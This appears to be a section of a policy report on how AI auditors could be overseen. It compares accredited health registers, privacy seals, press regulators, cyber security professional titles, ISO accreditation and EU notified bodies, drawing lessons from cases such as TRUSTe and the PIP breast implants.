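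The Society left the programme on 23 July 2021, according to the Professional Standards Authority's *Society of Homeopaths leaves the Accredited Registers programme* (2021). The PSA announced its public interest test six days later, so the test did not formally remove the Society. But the Society probably expected the test, because in April the PSA had reported support for taking more account of public interest and risk, and had planned changes for July. The Society blamed a change in fees, according to Good Thinking, which doubted that the Society could have met even the old standards. *The Society of Homeopaths withdraws from the Professional Standards Authority* (Ernst, 2021) quotes a statement in which the Society said that it and its members had put "tremendous effort" into dealing with the PSA's concerns.

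The Society's members could display the PSA's logo for more than four years after the PSA learned about CEASE. The logo may have led some parents of autistic children to trust a homeopath more, in which case accreditation did harm. But accreditation also gave the PSA its influence over the Society. By the end of 2020 the Society had contacted members about their websites, and references to CEASE had come down. Once the Society left, its members lost the logo but could continue to practise, and the PSA could no longer impose conditions on the Society.

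### A good register for a bad practice

The PSA designed the original scheme not to judge whether a treatment worked. It reasoned that patients should be free to choose lawful, harmless treatments, and that people who would use them anyway were better off if someone supervised the practitioners.

The Society of Homeopaths lost its accreditation because it ran its register badly. Under the rules of the time, it could have stayed accredited if it had dealt properly with complaints and stopped its members from making medical claims, even though neither change would have made homeopathy more effective.

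Patients did not necessarily understand the difference between a well-run register and a treatment that works. In the PSA's 2020 research, people who liked the idea of accredited registers were disappointed to learn that accreditation did not consider whether treatments worked. UKCP's *Our response to the consultation on the future shape* warned that appearing in the scheme alongside practices of doubtful legitimacy could also damage the reputation of UKCP's own register.

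The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) responded with the public interest test. Patients in particular had wanted the PSA to take more account of whether treatments worked, according to its *New ‘public interest’ test for accreditation decisions* (2021). The test can keep organisations out of the scheme. In March 2026 a panel decided that the International Foundation for Therapeutic and Counselling Choice did not provisionally meet it, although the foundation could still appeal. But the test has not removed complementary medicine from the scheme. Registers of acupuncturists and aromatherapists were still accredited that month, with no open conditions.

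AI auditing could have the same gap. A register could verify its members' qualifications and expel anyone who invented data, while every member used a bias test that missed most bias. An employer who saw the quality mark would probably assume that the test worked. The overseer could demand evidence for each method before accrediting a register, but AI auditing is a new occupation that hasn't had time to build up evidence, and the PSA's consultation pointed out that such a rule may exclude occupations in that position.

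### Should counselling need a licence?

The PSA acknowledged in 2020 that the scheme might fall short of what the public would expect, because therapists expelled from a register can keep seeing clients. Many of the organisations that run the registers shared this concern.

The last attempt to bring therapists under statutory regulation ran from 2007 to 2009 and, according to UKCP, deeply divided its members. The issue became prominent again after Ella Janneh won a civil case in June 2024 against her therapist for rape and sexual assault. She now leads a campaign for statutory regulation.

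In its principles for statutory regulation, UKCP asks for legal powers to investigate and remove practitioners, including those who move between registers to avoid being held to account. The registers have agreed to respect one another's decisions, but that agreement can't deal with a therapist who gives up registration altogether.

O'Malley (2026) reports in *Britain's therapy industry has an accountability problem* that a commission on the future of counselling and psychotherapy called for statutory regulation in November 2026. The commission found that the present arrangements did not provide "sufficient public protection". This finding is damaging because a group of six accredited registers, which had reason to hope for a more favourable one, had set up the commission as an independent body.

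Not all the registers want a licence. The National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society argues that statutory regulation could raise costs, cause a shortage of therapists and hinder the development of new kinds of therapy. It would rather keep accredited registers and explore alternatives such as licensing models that stop short of full statutory regulation. These are predictions rather than measured effects, and they come from an organisation that runs an accredited register. But a shortage would be a serious worry, because clients who can't find or afford a licensed therapist may get no help at all, and that harm would not appear in any count of complaints.

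A statutory regulator might also be slow. At the Health and Care Professions Council, which already regulates psychologists and arts therapists, the median case in 2025/26 took almost 163 weeks, or more than three years, from complaint to final decision, although the council could restrict a practitioner much sooner in an urgent case. Seven of the ten statutory regulators failed the PSA's standard on handling cases, mainly because they took too long. The nursing regulator met only 11 of the 18 standards in one review and nine in the next.

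The PSA can challenge statutory regulators' lenient decisions in court. It challenged 35 in 2025/26, and it won or settled 21 of the 24 appeals that concluded that year. It has no such power over accredited registers, so nobody can tell how many of their decisions would be successfully challenged.

The government had not accepted the case for a licence before the commission reported. In March 2026, Smyth told Parliament that her department had no current plans to regulate counsellors and psychotherapists by law or to set minimum training standards for them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services* (2026). The NHS guidance published six months later gives patients in NHS-funded care some of the protection of a licence, but it does much less for people who find a private therapist through a friend or an online advert.

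Some options fall between an accredited register and a full licence. In 2020 the PSA suggested licensing only occupations of intermediate risk, which would probably need new legislation. A narrower law could leave therapy open to everyone but let a tribunal ban individuals for serious misconduct. That would stop a dangerous therapist without requiring tens of thousands of others to get a licence, though usually only after the therapist had harmed someone. A similar law for AI auditing could allow bans on auditors who fabricate results while leaving journalists and academics free to test AI systems without a licence.

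## Why would auditors join a register they are free to ignore?

Accredited registers in British health care cover less than 7% of the roles they could cover, and AI auditors would be just as free to stay away. Most would probably treat joining as a business decision. An auditor who thinks this way joins if

V > F + S + D

V is the extra yearly profit from registration, F is the fee, and S is the yearly cost of meeting the register's standards, such as training and better records. D is the expected cost of discipline, which is the chance that the register will punish the auditor multiplied by the cost of the punishment.

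The people who run a register will want as many auditors as possible to pass this test, but buyers should care more about which ones do.

### When the wrong auditors join

Suppose one auditor is competent, well known and already has plenty of clients, so registration would add only £4,000 a year to her profit. Another does poor work and is unknown, so the register's logo would be worth £10,000 to him. If joining costs each of them £5,000 in total, he joins and she doesn't. A buyer who takes the logo as a sign of competence then hires the worse auditor.

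Now suppose the register asks for evidence of good work. Joining costs the competent auditor £2,000 because she already keeps proper records, but it would cost the less competent one £12,000 to bring his work up to standard. Only she joins, so the logo is now a reliable sign of competence.

If joining cost the good auditor and the bad one £3,000 each, both would join and the logo would not help a buyer choose between them. Raising the price to £5,000 would make the register worse, because the good auditor would leave and the bad one would stay. A register therefore can't improve its membership just by being expensive. It needs requirements that cost bad auditors more than good ones.

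Discipline can keep poor auditors out even if the entry rules don't. Suppose the fee and standards cost each auditor £2,000, and a published expulsion would cost either of them £50,000 in lost business. If the register has a one-in-five chance each year of catching the poor auditor, his expected cost of discipline is £10,000, which brings his total to £12,000, so he stays out. If the competent auditor has a 1% chance of being wrongly expelled, her expected cost of discipline is £500 and she still joins. But if the register never investigates anyone, the poor auditor joins too. Competent auditors also have reason to care how a register handles complaints, since a client angry about a harsh report might make one.

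Economists call it adverse selection when the people with most reason to sign up are the ones the other side least wants. The example leaves out competent but unknown auditors, who could gain a lot from a good register and would lose most if poor auditors made its logo worthless.

### The TRUSTe seal

Privacy seals for websites offer a rare chance to measure who joins a voluntary scheme. TRUSTe, a private certifier, sold the best-known seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without it among about half a million of the web's most popular sites. He judged them using data from the company SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address, counted the messages that followed, and installed the site's downloads on virtual computers to scan for spyware.

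By this measure, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of sites without one. Complex sites have more ways to fail such tests, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Sites with the seal were still less likely to be trustworthy, and the same was true when he controlled for a site's popularity and type of web address.

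TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year but relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. So the standards and the threat of discipline put little burden on a bad site, while the seal could make its visitors less wary.

BBBOnLine, a competing seal, charged nearly as much but checked more. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, one of a network of American business-standards groups, and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy. With so few sites, the difference could be due to chance, and it was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. The seal later closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. An AI register could also attract too few members if it is strict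 before buyers have any reason to ask for registered auditors.

TRUSTe's membership also seems to have got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. This trend is approximate, because Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour. He suggests that respectable founding companies gave the seal a good name and users were slow to change their opinion of it, which made it worth having for sites with worse practices. A register that opened with the best-known AI auditors could decline in the same way.

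TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. Both claims could be true and members could still be worse than average if the worst sites were the most likely to apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor marked sites down for junk mail and intrusive advertising software, which TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to what users feared, even if members followed TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, though SiteAdvisor's tests were automated.

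No outside body oversaw TRUSTe. The Professional Standards Authority audits registers' complaint files and would have had good reason to investigate thousands of complaints that never led to a change. Edelman proposed milder remedies, such as publishing complaints about certified sites and making certifiers liable for negligent certification.

### Press regulators that never applied

A good oversight body is little use if the organisations it was set up to oversee don't apply. After newspapers were caught hacking phones, the Leveson Inquiry of 2011–12 recommended independent self-regulation of the British press. The Press Recognition Panel, created in 2014, does for press regulators roughly what the PSA does for health registers. It approves regulators that apply and meet 29 criteria on matters such as independence, complaints and funding, but doesn't regulate newspapers itself.

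The Panel has approved one regulator, Impress, whose members are mostly small publishers. Impress lists more than 200 publications and charges from £50 a year, so the fee can't be keeping most publishers out. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) is much larger. Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive* gives an older count of more than 2,600 titles. IPSO has never applied for approval, and its *Response to Press Recognition Panel’s annual report* (2021) says it doesn't intend to.

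Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 was meant to give publishers an incentive to join an approved regulator. A publisher that stayed outside might have had to pay both sides' costs in a legal claim even if it won, while members would have had protection from costs. But no government brought the section into force, and Parliament repealed it in May 2024. The UK government's *Assessment of Impacts* argued that press standards had risen, that the section would threaten publishers already short of money, and that the vast majority of publishers had not joined an approved regulator. The last point is a weak argument against the incentive, because the section was never in force when publishers chose not to join.

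A smaller incentive, concerning exemplary damages, did take effect in 2015. Courts award these damages to punish a defendant as well as to compensate the victim. According to the Press Recognition Panel's *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025), publishers have largely avoided the risk of such damages by settling nearly all claims. The Panel concludes that joining now brings them "no meaningful advantage".

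Publishers could also join IPSO, which let them tell the public that they had a regulator without accepting the Press Recognition Panel's criteria. The Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) found that IPSO had never issued a fine or opened a standards investigation. In 2025 it upheld 53 complaints at a hearing, out of 6,284 that it had rejected or assessed. This low rate doesn't prove that IPSO is lenient, because many complaints may be weak. The Panel also has an interest in IPSO's members joining its own system. AI audit firms could likewise set up an undemanding register and never submit it for accreditation, and buyers would then have to know the difference between its logo and the accredited register's.

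The Press Recognition Panel is still looking for an incentive for publishers to join approved regulators. Its *PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper* (2026) proposed reserving publishers' special legal privileges, and any future prominence on online platforms, for members of those regulators. It has also invited bids for research, due to finish in January 2027, into what incentives would cost and achieve (Press Recognition Panel, 2026).

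Newspapers objected that a press regulator with official backing might threaten their freedom to criticise the government. Most AI auditors do not have this objection, so they might be easier to persuade, though journalists who audit AI systems could raise it too.

### Professional titles in cyber security

The UK Cyber Security Council is a closer model for AI auditing, and the UK government discusses it as an example in its AI assurance roadmap. The Council received its royal charter in 2022. It keeps a register of practitioners and sets the standards of competence they must meet (UK Cyber Security Council, 2023). The Cyber Scheme's *Establishing Chartership in the cyber security industry* describes the Council as the only body in the UK that can award professional titles in the field.

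The Council licenses four existing bodies, including The Cyber Scheme, to assess candidates for its Practitioner, Principal and Chartered titles. People can qualify in specialisms such as security testing or audit and assurance, which are close to the work of some AI evaluators and auditors. In April 2026 the Council opened a fourth title, Associate, for people seeking their first job in the field (Salivio, 2026, *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants*). It planned to assess candidates for this title itself.

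Few people have joined. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) records 386 additions to the register that year, up from 231 the year before. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) puts the cyber security workforce at about 143,000, so the two years' additions amount to less than 0.5% of it. Two government-backed funds also reduced the cost of registration for 306 people in the year to March 2025, although some of them may not have been among the 386.

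The Council's income was about £1.5 million. Professional titles brought in £223,490 of that, and most of the rest came from a government grant that is shrinking each year. The trustees expected to meet their bills for at least 12 months, but warned of a "material uncertainty" after that if commercial income didn't grow as forecast. A new AI register would probably need a subsidy too, possibly for years.

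The clearest demand for the titles comes from government contracts. CHECK is a government scheme for companies that test public-sector networks for weaknesses. The UK Cyber Security Council states that every CHECK team leader had to hold a Principal or Chartered title by 31 March 2025. Testers without one can still work for private clients.

The Council wants to make registration a requirement for all cyber professionals. The Cyber Scheme (2026) has proposed a weaker rule to Parliament, in amendments to a cyber security bill. Regulated organisations would have to "have regard to" the Council's titles, but could hire someone without a title if they had a good reason. The Cyber Scheme assesses candidates for those titles, so it would gain from the change.

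### Who could create the demand?

AI audit firms could find buyers for registration in several places, and some of those buyers would want a strict register more than others.

| Source of demand | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | Public bodies hire registered auditors, or buy AI only from companies that use them | It doesn't reach companies that sell nothing to the state |
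| Insurance | Insurers charge less to cover an AI system that a registered auditor has checked | Insurers need a record of claims before they can tell whether registered auditors reduce losses |
| Investors | Investors ask for a registered auditor's report before putting money into a company | They may care only about failures big enough to affect the company's value |
| Legal safe harbour | A company faces less liability if a registered auditor has approved its system | Companies will look for the most lenient auditor on the register |
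| Duty to use registered auditors | The law requires certain companies to hire from the register | Auditors who fail to get in lose that whole market |

Insurers, unlike most clients, have a reason to want strict auditors. An employer often wants a report to show to other people, but an insurer that covers the employer against discrimination claims loses money if the auditor misses the discrimination. Investors have a similar but less direct incentive. A safe harbour, by contrast, gives a company the same legal protection whichever auditor on the register it uses, so the company has little reason to choose a strict one.

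Market pressure alone may not persuade auditors to join. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* reports on a July 2025 study in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed people who work in AI assurance. The study suggested that companies might buy assurance to protect their reputation, win customers or reassure investors. But the interviewees thought these incentives were too weak without regulation, especially rules on liability. One of them, who worked on certifying AI audits, thought the simplest way to build the profession was to make audits compulsory. People who sell audits would benefit from such a rule, but the small number of cyber security registrations suggests that they may be right that voluntary demand is weak.

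Different companies may also need different incentives. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a series by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, found that some companies seek certification because of their values or to stand out from competitors. Moderately interested companies respond to market rewards, and the least interested may need rules. The unit warned that some sustainability labels had failed because consumers didn't recognise them.

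Government procurement looks like the best place to start, because a government can change the terms of its own contracts without waiting for a new law about private companies. It could begin by preferring registered auditors and require them only once the register had enough members to give buyers a real choice. If it required them too early, the few registered firms could raise their prices.

All these incentives also make registration more valuable to bad auditors. Suppose a new law makes registration worth £60,000 a year to each of the two invented auditors. Costs of £12,000 will no longer keep the bad one out. He might spend the money on learning to do the job properly, in which case the register has improved the market. But he might spend it on a consultant who produces convincing paperwork, and the register would then admit him and give him access to clients who are legally obliged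 to choose from its list. As registration becomes more valuable, a register can rely less on bad auditors staying away and has to examine auditors' actual work more carefully.

More thorough checks can put off good auditors too. The UK government's roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the cost. A wait that long might put a small, competent audit firm out of business but would have little effect on a large consultancy.

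### Is it still voluntary?

If buyers must use the register, auditors may have no real choice about joining. Opponents of section 40 made a similar point. Guy Black, a member of the House of Lords, said it would "hold a gun to the head" of the press.

The objection is weakest for procurement. Customers may choose whom to hire, and the official notes to the Health and Social Care Act count a register as voluntary even if the law requires membership for a specific purpose only. A cyber security tester who dislikes the Council can find other clients. Section 40 was harsher because a publisher that did not join an approved regulator could have had to pay the costs of a case it won.

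Requiring private companies to use registered auditors could make a voluntary register very close to a licence. In New York, for example, many employers buy bias audits because the law requires it. If the law also required them to hire registered auditors, a specialist in those audits who couldn't register would lose most of their business.

Near-compulsory registration might still be justified where bad audits do serious harm, but the register would then need stronger safeguards. A duty to use registered auditors would weaken the Department of Health's case for simpler discipline on voluntary registers, because auditors who were removed could lose their livelihood. Expelled auditors would need a full hearing and an independent appeal, and rejected applicants would need a way to challenge established competitors who tried to keep them out. These safeguards would reduce the register's cost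 advantage over a licence.

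## What does ISO accreditation vouch for, and what does it leave out?

ISO accreditation is another way, besides a register, to vouch for an AI auditor. Laboratories, inspectors and certifiers in many industries rely on it. A national body examines an organisation against an international standard and decides whether it is competent to test, inspect or certify. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standards, often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Britain's accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which the government appoints but does not run.

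In September 2025 UKAS had not accredited anyone to issue certificates in AI assurance. By the end of 2026 it had accredited at least three firms that certify companies and one that certifies individual auditors. British buyers can now hire an accredited AI auditor, but the accreditation covers less than many of them would expect.

### The chain behind one certificate

Suppose a company that sells hiring software advertises that it is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. This standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Its certification depends on three assessments.

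| Organisation assessed | Assessor | Standard | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software company | A certifier | ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing its AI |
| The certifier | A national accreditation body, such as UKAS | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | Whether the certifier is impartial and consistent, and its auditors competent |
| The accreditation body | Experts from other countries' accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 | Whether it assesses certifiers properly |

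According to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the software company must have a process for finding and reducing risks, assess how its AI affects people, and control its data and security. The certifier's auditors first read the documents to judge whether the company is ready, then check whether staff follow the company's own policies. They return for a lighter audit in each of the next two years and reassess the whole system in the third.

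ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, including systems for controlling pollution or product quality. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers of AI management systems. BSI (2025) presented the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI, Britain's national standards body, convened the British experts who worked on the standard. It also sells certification, so it gains if buyers avoid unaccredited competitors.

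NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces many of the rules. An auditor needs education equivalent to a university degree, four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent practice in auditing management systems, though not necessarily AI ones. Team leaders normally need experience from three AI management audits, but during a transition period of up to two years after 2025 they can count information security audits instead.

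The rules on independence are stricter than anything in the health-care standards for registers. A certifier may not carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies, or advise them on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. The people who did the audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate. But the client still chooses the certifier and pays for the certificate.

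Outsiders also assess UKAS. Eleven experts from other European accreditation bodies reviewed it in November 2024 and found only minor things to improve, according to UKAS (2025). The reviewers have reason to be fair because their own organisations can expect similar visits, but this could make them either careful or lenient.

### Who tests the model?

None of these three assessments has to include a test of an AI model. The standard requires the certifier's auditors to gather evidence by interviewing people, watching them work, and reviewing documents and records. It allows other methods but doesn't require them.

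At the hiring software company, an auditor might ask who is responsible for checking the software for bias, read the record of the last check and interview the engineer who ran it. If the company's procedure calls for a check every quarter and the company missed two, the auditor should report a failure. If the company ran all four checks using a method that misses most bias, the auditor might notice, because the audit team is required to know something about bias and data quality. But the audit team doesn't have to run a better test and compare the results.

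The company can also ask to withhold its source code and raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without them. If it can't, the audit must wait until the company grants access. This is a useful protection that many AI auditors in Britain lack. But auditing a management system requires much less access than measuring how an AI system affects job applicants.

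The standards state these limits openly. According to NABCB, the certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, and a certification audit does not check legal compliance. But a job applicant is unlikely to see the certificate, and an employer may see only a logo on the seller's website.

There is a reasonable case for checking management instead of models. A company may update its software every week, so a test result can soon be out of date, whereas a company with good procedures should keep testing after the auditors leave. An auditor can also examine procedures without solving the scientific problem of how to measure a model. But this case assumes that companies with good procedures produce safer AI, and the standard is only three years old, so there has been little time to find out whether they do.

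### How far have accreditation bodies got?

The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), the American accreditation body, opened its programme for AI certifiers in January 2024. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reported in September 2025 that MHM Advisory was the first accredited certifier in Canada.

That month UKAS listed seven certifiers close to the end of its pilot and said another 12 were working on their applications. Its assessors were watching certifiers' auditors at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. Watching a real audit tests competence better than reading a certifier's manual, and a register that relied on paperwork could improve by observing audits too.

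BSI was the first of the seven to gain accreditation, which it announced on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025). Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported a second in March 2026, and LRQA has also announced its accreditation. By early December 2026, the pilot had ended and UKAS was handling applications as part of its normal work, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

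More certifiers gained accreditation elsewhere during 2026. ANAB accredited the German certifier DQS in February (DQS (2026)) and the American firm ControlCase with effect from 13 August (ControlCase). *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon (2026)) reported in July that the accounting firm Aprio had also been accredited. These firms certify management systems, so their number is weak evidence of how many organisations can competently test a model.

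BSI also added American accreditation to its British and Dutch ones in March (BSI (2026)). AI certifiers can apply to accreditation bodies in several countries, whereas health registers can apply only to the Professional Standards Authority, so there is some risk that certifiers will seek out the most lenient body. The peer reviews are meant to keep the bodies equally strict. BSI went through three assessments, so it was plainly not looking for the easiest one.

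### Certificates for people

ISO/IEC 17024, the part of ISO accreditation closest to a register, covers organisations that certify individuals. On 18 August 2026 UKAS accredited PECB, a training and certification company, to certify lead auditors of AI management systems and the "lead implementers" who set these systems up. According to PECB (2026), it was the first body UKAS accredited for this purpose. TRECCERT, another certification company, had already announced accreditation from ANAB for its own versions of the two certificates.

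According to TRECCERT, ANAB examined whether the certifier bases its assessment on a study of what the job involves, keeps its examinations secure and reliable, and makes sure that certified people remain competent. Candidates take the examination online under remote supervision, at a standard price of €699.

A register of AI auditors could accept a certificate of this kind as evidence of part of what an auditor needs to know, which would reduce the testing it has to do of candidates. But the PECB and TRECCERT certificates concern the auditing of management systems. Someone could hold one and still be unable to build a practice network for a hacking test or notice that most records in a dataset omit the applicant's race.

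Under ISO/IEC 17024, a certifier can withdraw an auditor's certificate for bad behavior. But the certifier only has to confirm on request whether a certificate is valid, whereas an accredited health register must publish an entry for each practitioner, including any restrictions.

### Could an evaluation laboratory be accredited?

Other standards apply more closely to the work of checking an AI system itself. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, reviews its members separately for each kind of work.

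| Standard | Work it covers | A possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration | Measuring how often a face-recognition system makes mistakes |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection, which may rely on professional judgement | Examining one employer's hiring tool and how the employer uses it |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certification of products, processes and services | Certifying that a particular version of a product meets a published standard |

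ISO/IEC 17025 would suit an AI evaluator best, because it covers technical competence in producing results. A laboratory must use suitable methods and show that they work for their intended purpose. It must also estimate its measurement uncertainty (the range within which the true value probably lies) and, where possible, compare its results with those of other laboratories.

These rules could have improved the New York bias audits. An accredited laboratory has to report uncertainty that could change whether a result meets a limit. In the earlier example, the audit would have reported an impact ratio of 0.8 for women, but because the sex of 50 applicants was unknown, the ratio could have been anywhere from about 0.53 to 1. A laboratory following ISO/IEC 17025 would have had to report that range if a client was comparing the ratio with the 0.8 threshold.

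Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to fit into the standard. Suppose a laboratory gives a model 200 hacking tasks and the model completes 100. If the tasks are a random sample of relevant tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 43% to 57%. A second laboratory then gives the same model better software and more attempts, and it completes 150. Both laboratories counted correctly, but most of the uncertainty about what the model can do came from the first laboratory's choice of set-up, which its confidence interval did not cover.

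Evaluators have no agreed way to quantify that kind of uncertainty. They also have few reference methods, which are standard procedures that a laboratory can check its own against. A chemistry laboratory can buy a sample with a known amount of lead to test whether its instruments measure correctly. AI evaluators can't run the same check, because nobody can supply a frontier model whose full hacking ability is already known.

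ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory develop its own method if it validates the method, and estimate uncertainty from theory or experience where a rigorous calculation isn't possible. Laboratories that evaluate the security of technology products under the Common Criteria already work to the standard, even though they can't be sure of finding every weakness. So an AI laboratory could probably gain accreditation for a narrow claim, such as the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes under stated conditions.

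ISO accreditation would give the reader of a report good reason to believe that the testing laboratory had tested the version it named, kept proper records and reported failures as well as successes. It would not show whether a more skilful evaluator could get the model to do more, which is what a company deciding on a release most needs to know. A laboratory could badly mislead clients if it let them assume that accreditation covers this too.

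UKAS helped to set up the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium, an international group. Its chair, Adam Leon Smith, writes that the group wants harmonised approaches to AI testing and a way for countries to recognise one another's AI certificates. In October 2026, BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). These schemes go beyond management systems, but a certifier can launch a scheme before an accreditation body has approved the certifier's work under it.

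The UK government thought in 2025 that the AI assurance market was not yet mature enough to benefit fully from accrediting firms. That seems right for tests of dangerous capabilities but too cautious for simpler measurements.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives a legal role to some approved assessors, called notified bodies, which member states designate to check products before they go on sale. A national authority examines each assessor's independence and competence, sometimes with help from the country's accreditation body, and can later suspend or withdraw the designation.

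Few kinds of high-risk AI need a notified body under the Act. A company that sells hiring software, for example, can assess its own product. Sellers of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, need a notified body unless they have fully applied the relevant official standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already apply to those products, which often involve a notified body.

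When the Act requires a notified body for a biometric system, that body has more power to examine the AI itself than a certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001. The notified body reviews the technical documentation as well as the company's quality management. It can ask for the training data, must run its own tests if the company's tests are unsatisfactory, and can get access to the model when other ways of checking have failed.

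An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems, including these assessments, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Until then, notified bodies will have little experience under the Act for other schemes to learn from. They do have a long record in medical devices, which includes one of the worst failures of an approved assessor.

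### The PIP breast implants

In 2010 French authorities found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Many thousands of women had received its implants. PIP's quality system had passed the audits by TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP had appointed.

One of these women, Elisabeth Schmitt, got her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). She argued that the auditors could have discovered the fraud by properly checking PIP's business records, visiting unannounced and testing the implants.

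The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that the law then in force did not generally require a notified body to do any of these three things, but that it did have to act if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect device users, but left national courts to decide whether users could claim damages from them.

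National courts had already disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found the company liable to French victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The German courts that had ruled on the question by the time of that article had found it not liable.

A government had judged TÜV Rheinland fit to audit manufacturers and designated it to do so. That designation could not protect women from a manufacturer that deceived its auditors, particularly when the rules did not require the auditors to open an implant. A company could deceive an accredited AI certifier in a similar way, by showing it careful bias tests of one version of its software while selling another. The certifier's auditors could follow every mandatory step without running the version on sale.

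The EU later required unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers, which would have made PIP's fraud harder to hide. In its 2026 statement *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection firms, complained that a proposed reform would largely abolish these audits. In December it added that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks and would lose business, but the PIP case suggests the warning deserves attention.

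A register might not have caught PIP either. Counselling registers rely mainly on complaints to find bad practice, and a woman with a faulty implant could not know what was inside it until something went wrong. For AI auditing, the case supports rules about how audits are done, such as requiring surprise visits and independent tests, whichever system approves the auditors.

### Accreditation and registers compared

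The comparison below uses certification to ISO/IEC 42001 as the example of ISO accreditation and the British health-care scheme as the example of an accredited register.

| Question | ISO accreditation | Accredited register |
|---|---|---|
| What does the oversight body approve? | An organisation, for specific kinds of work | A body that registers individual practitioners |
| Who hears complaints? | The certifier hears complaints about a company it certified; the accreditation body hears complaints about the certifier | The register hears complaints about practitioners; the oversight body cannot change its decisions |
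| Can anyone discipline an individual? | The auditor's employer can; a separate personal certificate can also be withdrawn | The register can restrict, suspend or expel the practitioner |
| Does anyone test whether the practice is worthwhile? | The chain of standards does not require evidence that certification makes AI safer | The register must pass the public interest test |
| Does approval count abroad? | Yes, through international agreements between accreditation bodies | The scheme provides for no recognition abroad |

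Recognition abroad is a large advantage for firms that sell AI audits in several countries. UKAS describes the principle as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". In 2026 a single worldwide arrangement replaced two older ones, according to UKAS, and accreditation bodies must pass peer review to belong to it. But a British certifier can't act as a notified body under the AI Act unless the EU makes an agreement with Britain that allows it.

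ISO accreditation also covers firms. If a firm pressures its staff to soften their findings, a register of individuals can punish only the staff who gave in, while an accreditation body can suspend the firm's accreditation.

Accreditation does much less for someone harmed by an AI system. Suppose an applicant believes that certified hiring software rejected her because of her race. If she complains to the certifier, NABCB's checklist requires the certifier to consider whether the company's management system is working and to pass a valid complaint on to the company. The certifier, the company and the applicant then decide together whether to make the matter public. A register of auditors couldn't get her the job either, but it could investigate whether the software's auditor had been careless and publish the result where future clients could find it.

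The applicant would also have little reason to turn to UKAS. PECB's announcement describes UKAS as "not a regulating, policing, monitoring or standards-defining body". UKAS can withdraw a certifier's accreditation, but the standards it applies were written to assess organisations' competence and impartiality, not whether their work does enough good to deserve official approval.

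## What does the oversight of financial auditors show?

Investors rely on auditors to check companies' accounts, but the companies choose the auditors and pay them. AI auditors have the same conflict of interest, and governments have been trying to manage it in accounting for about ninety years. The United States first left auditors to themselves and then relied on a voluntary scheme run by their profession. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors read auditors' files.

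### The voluntary scheme before Enron

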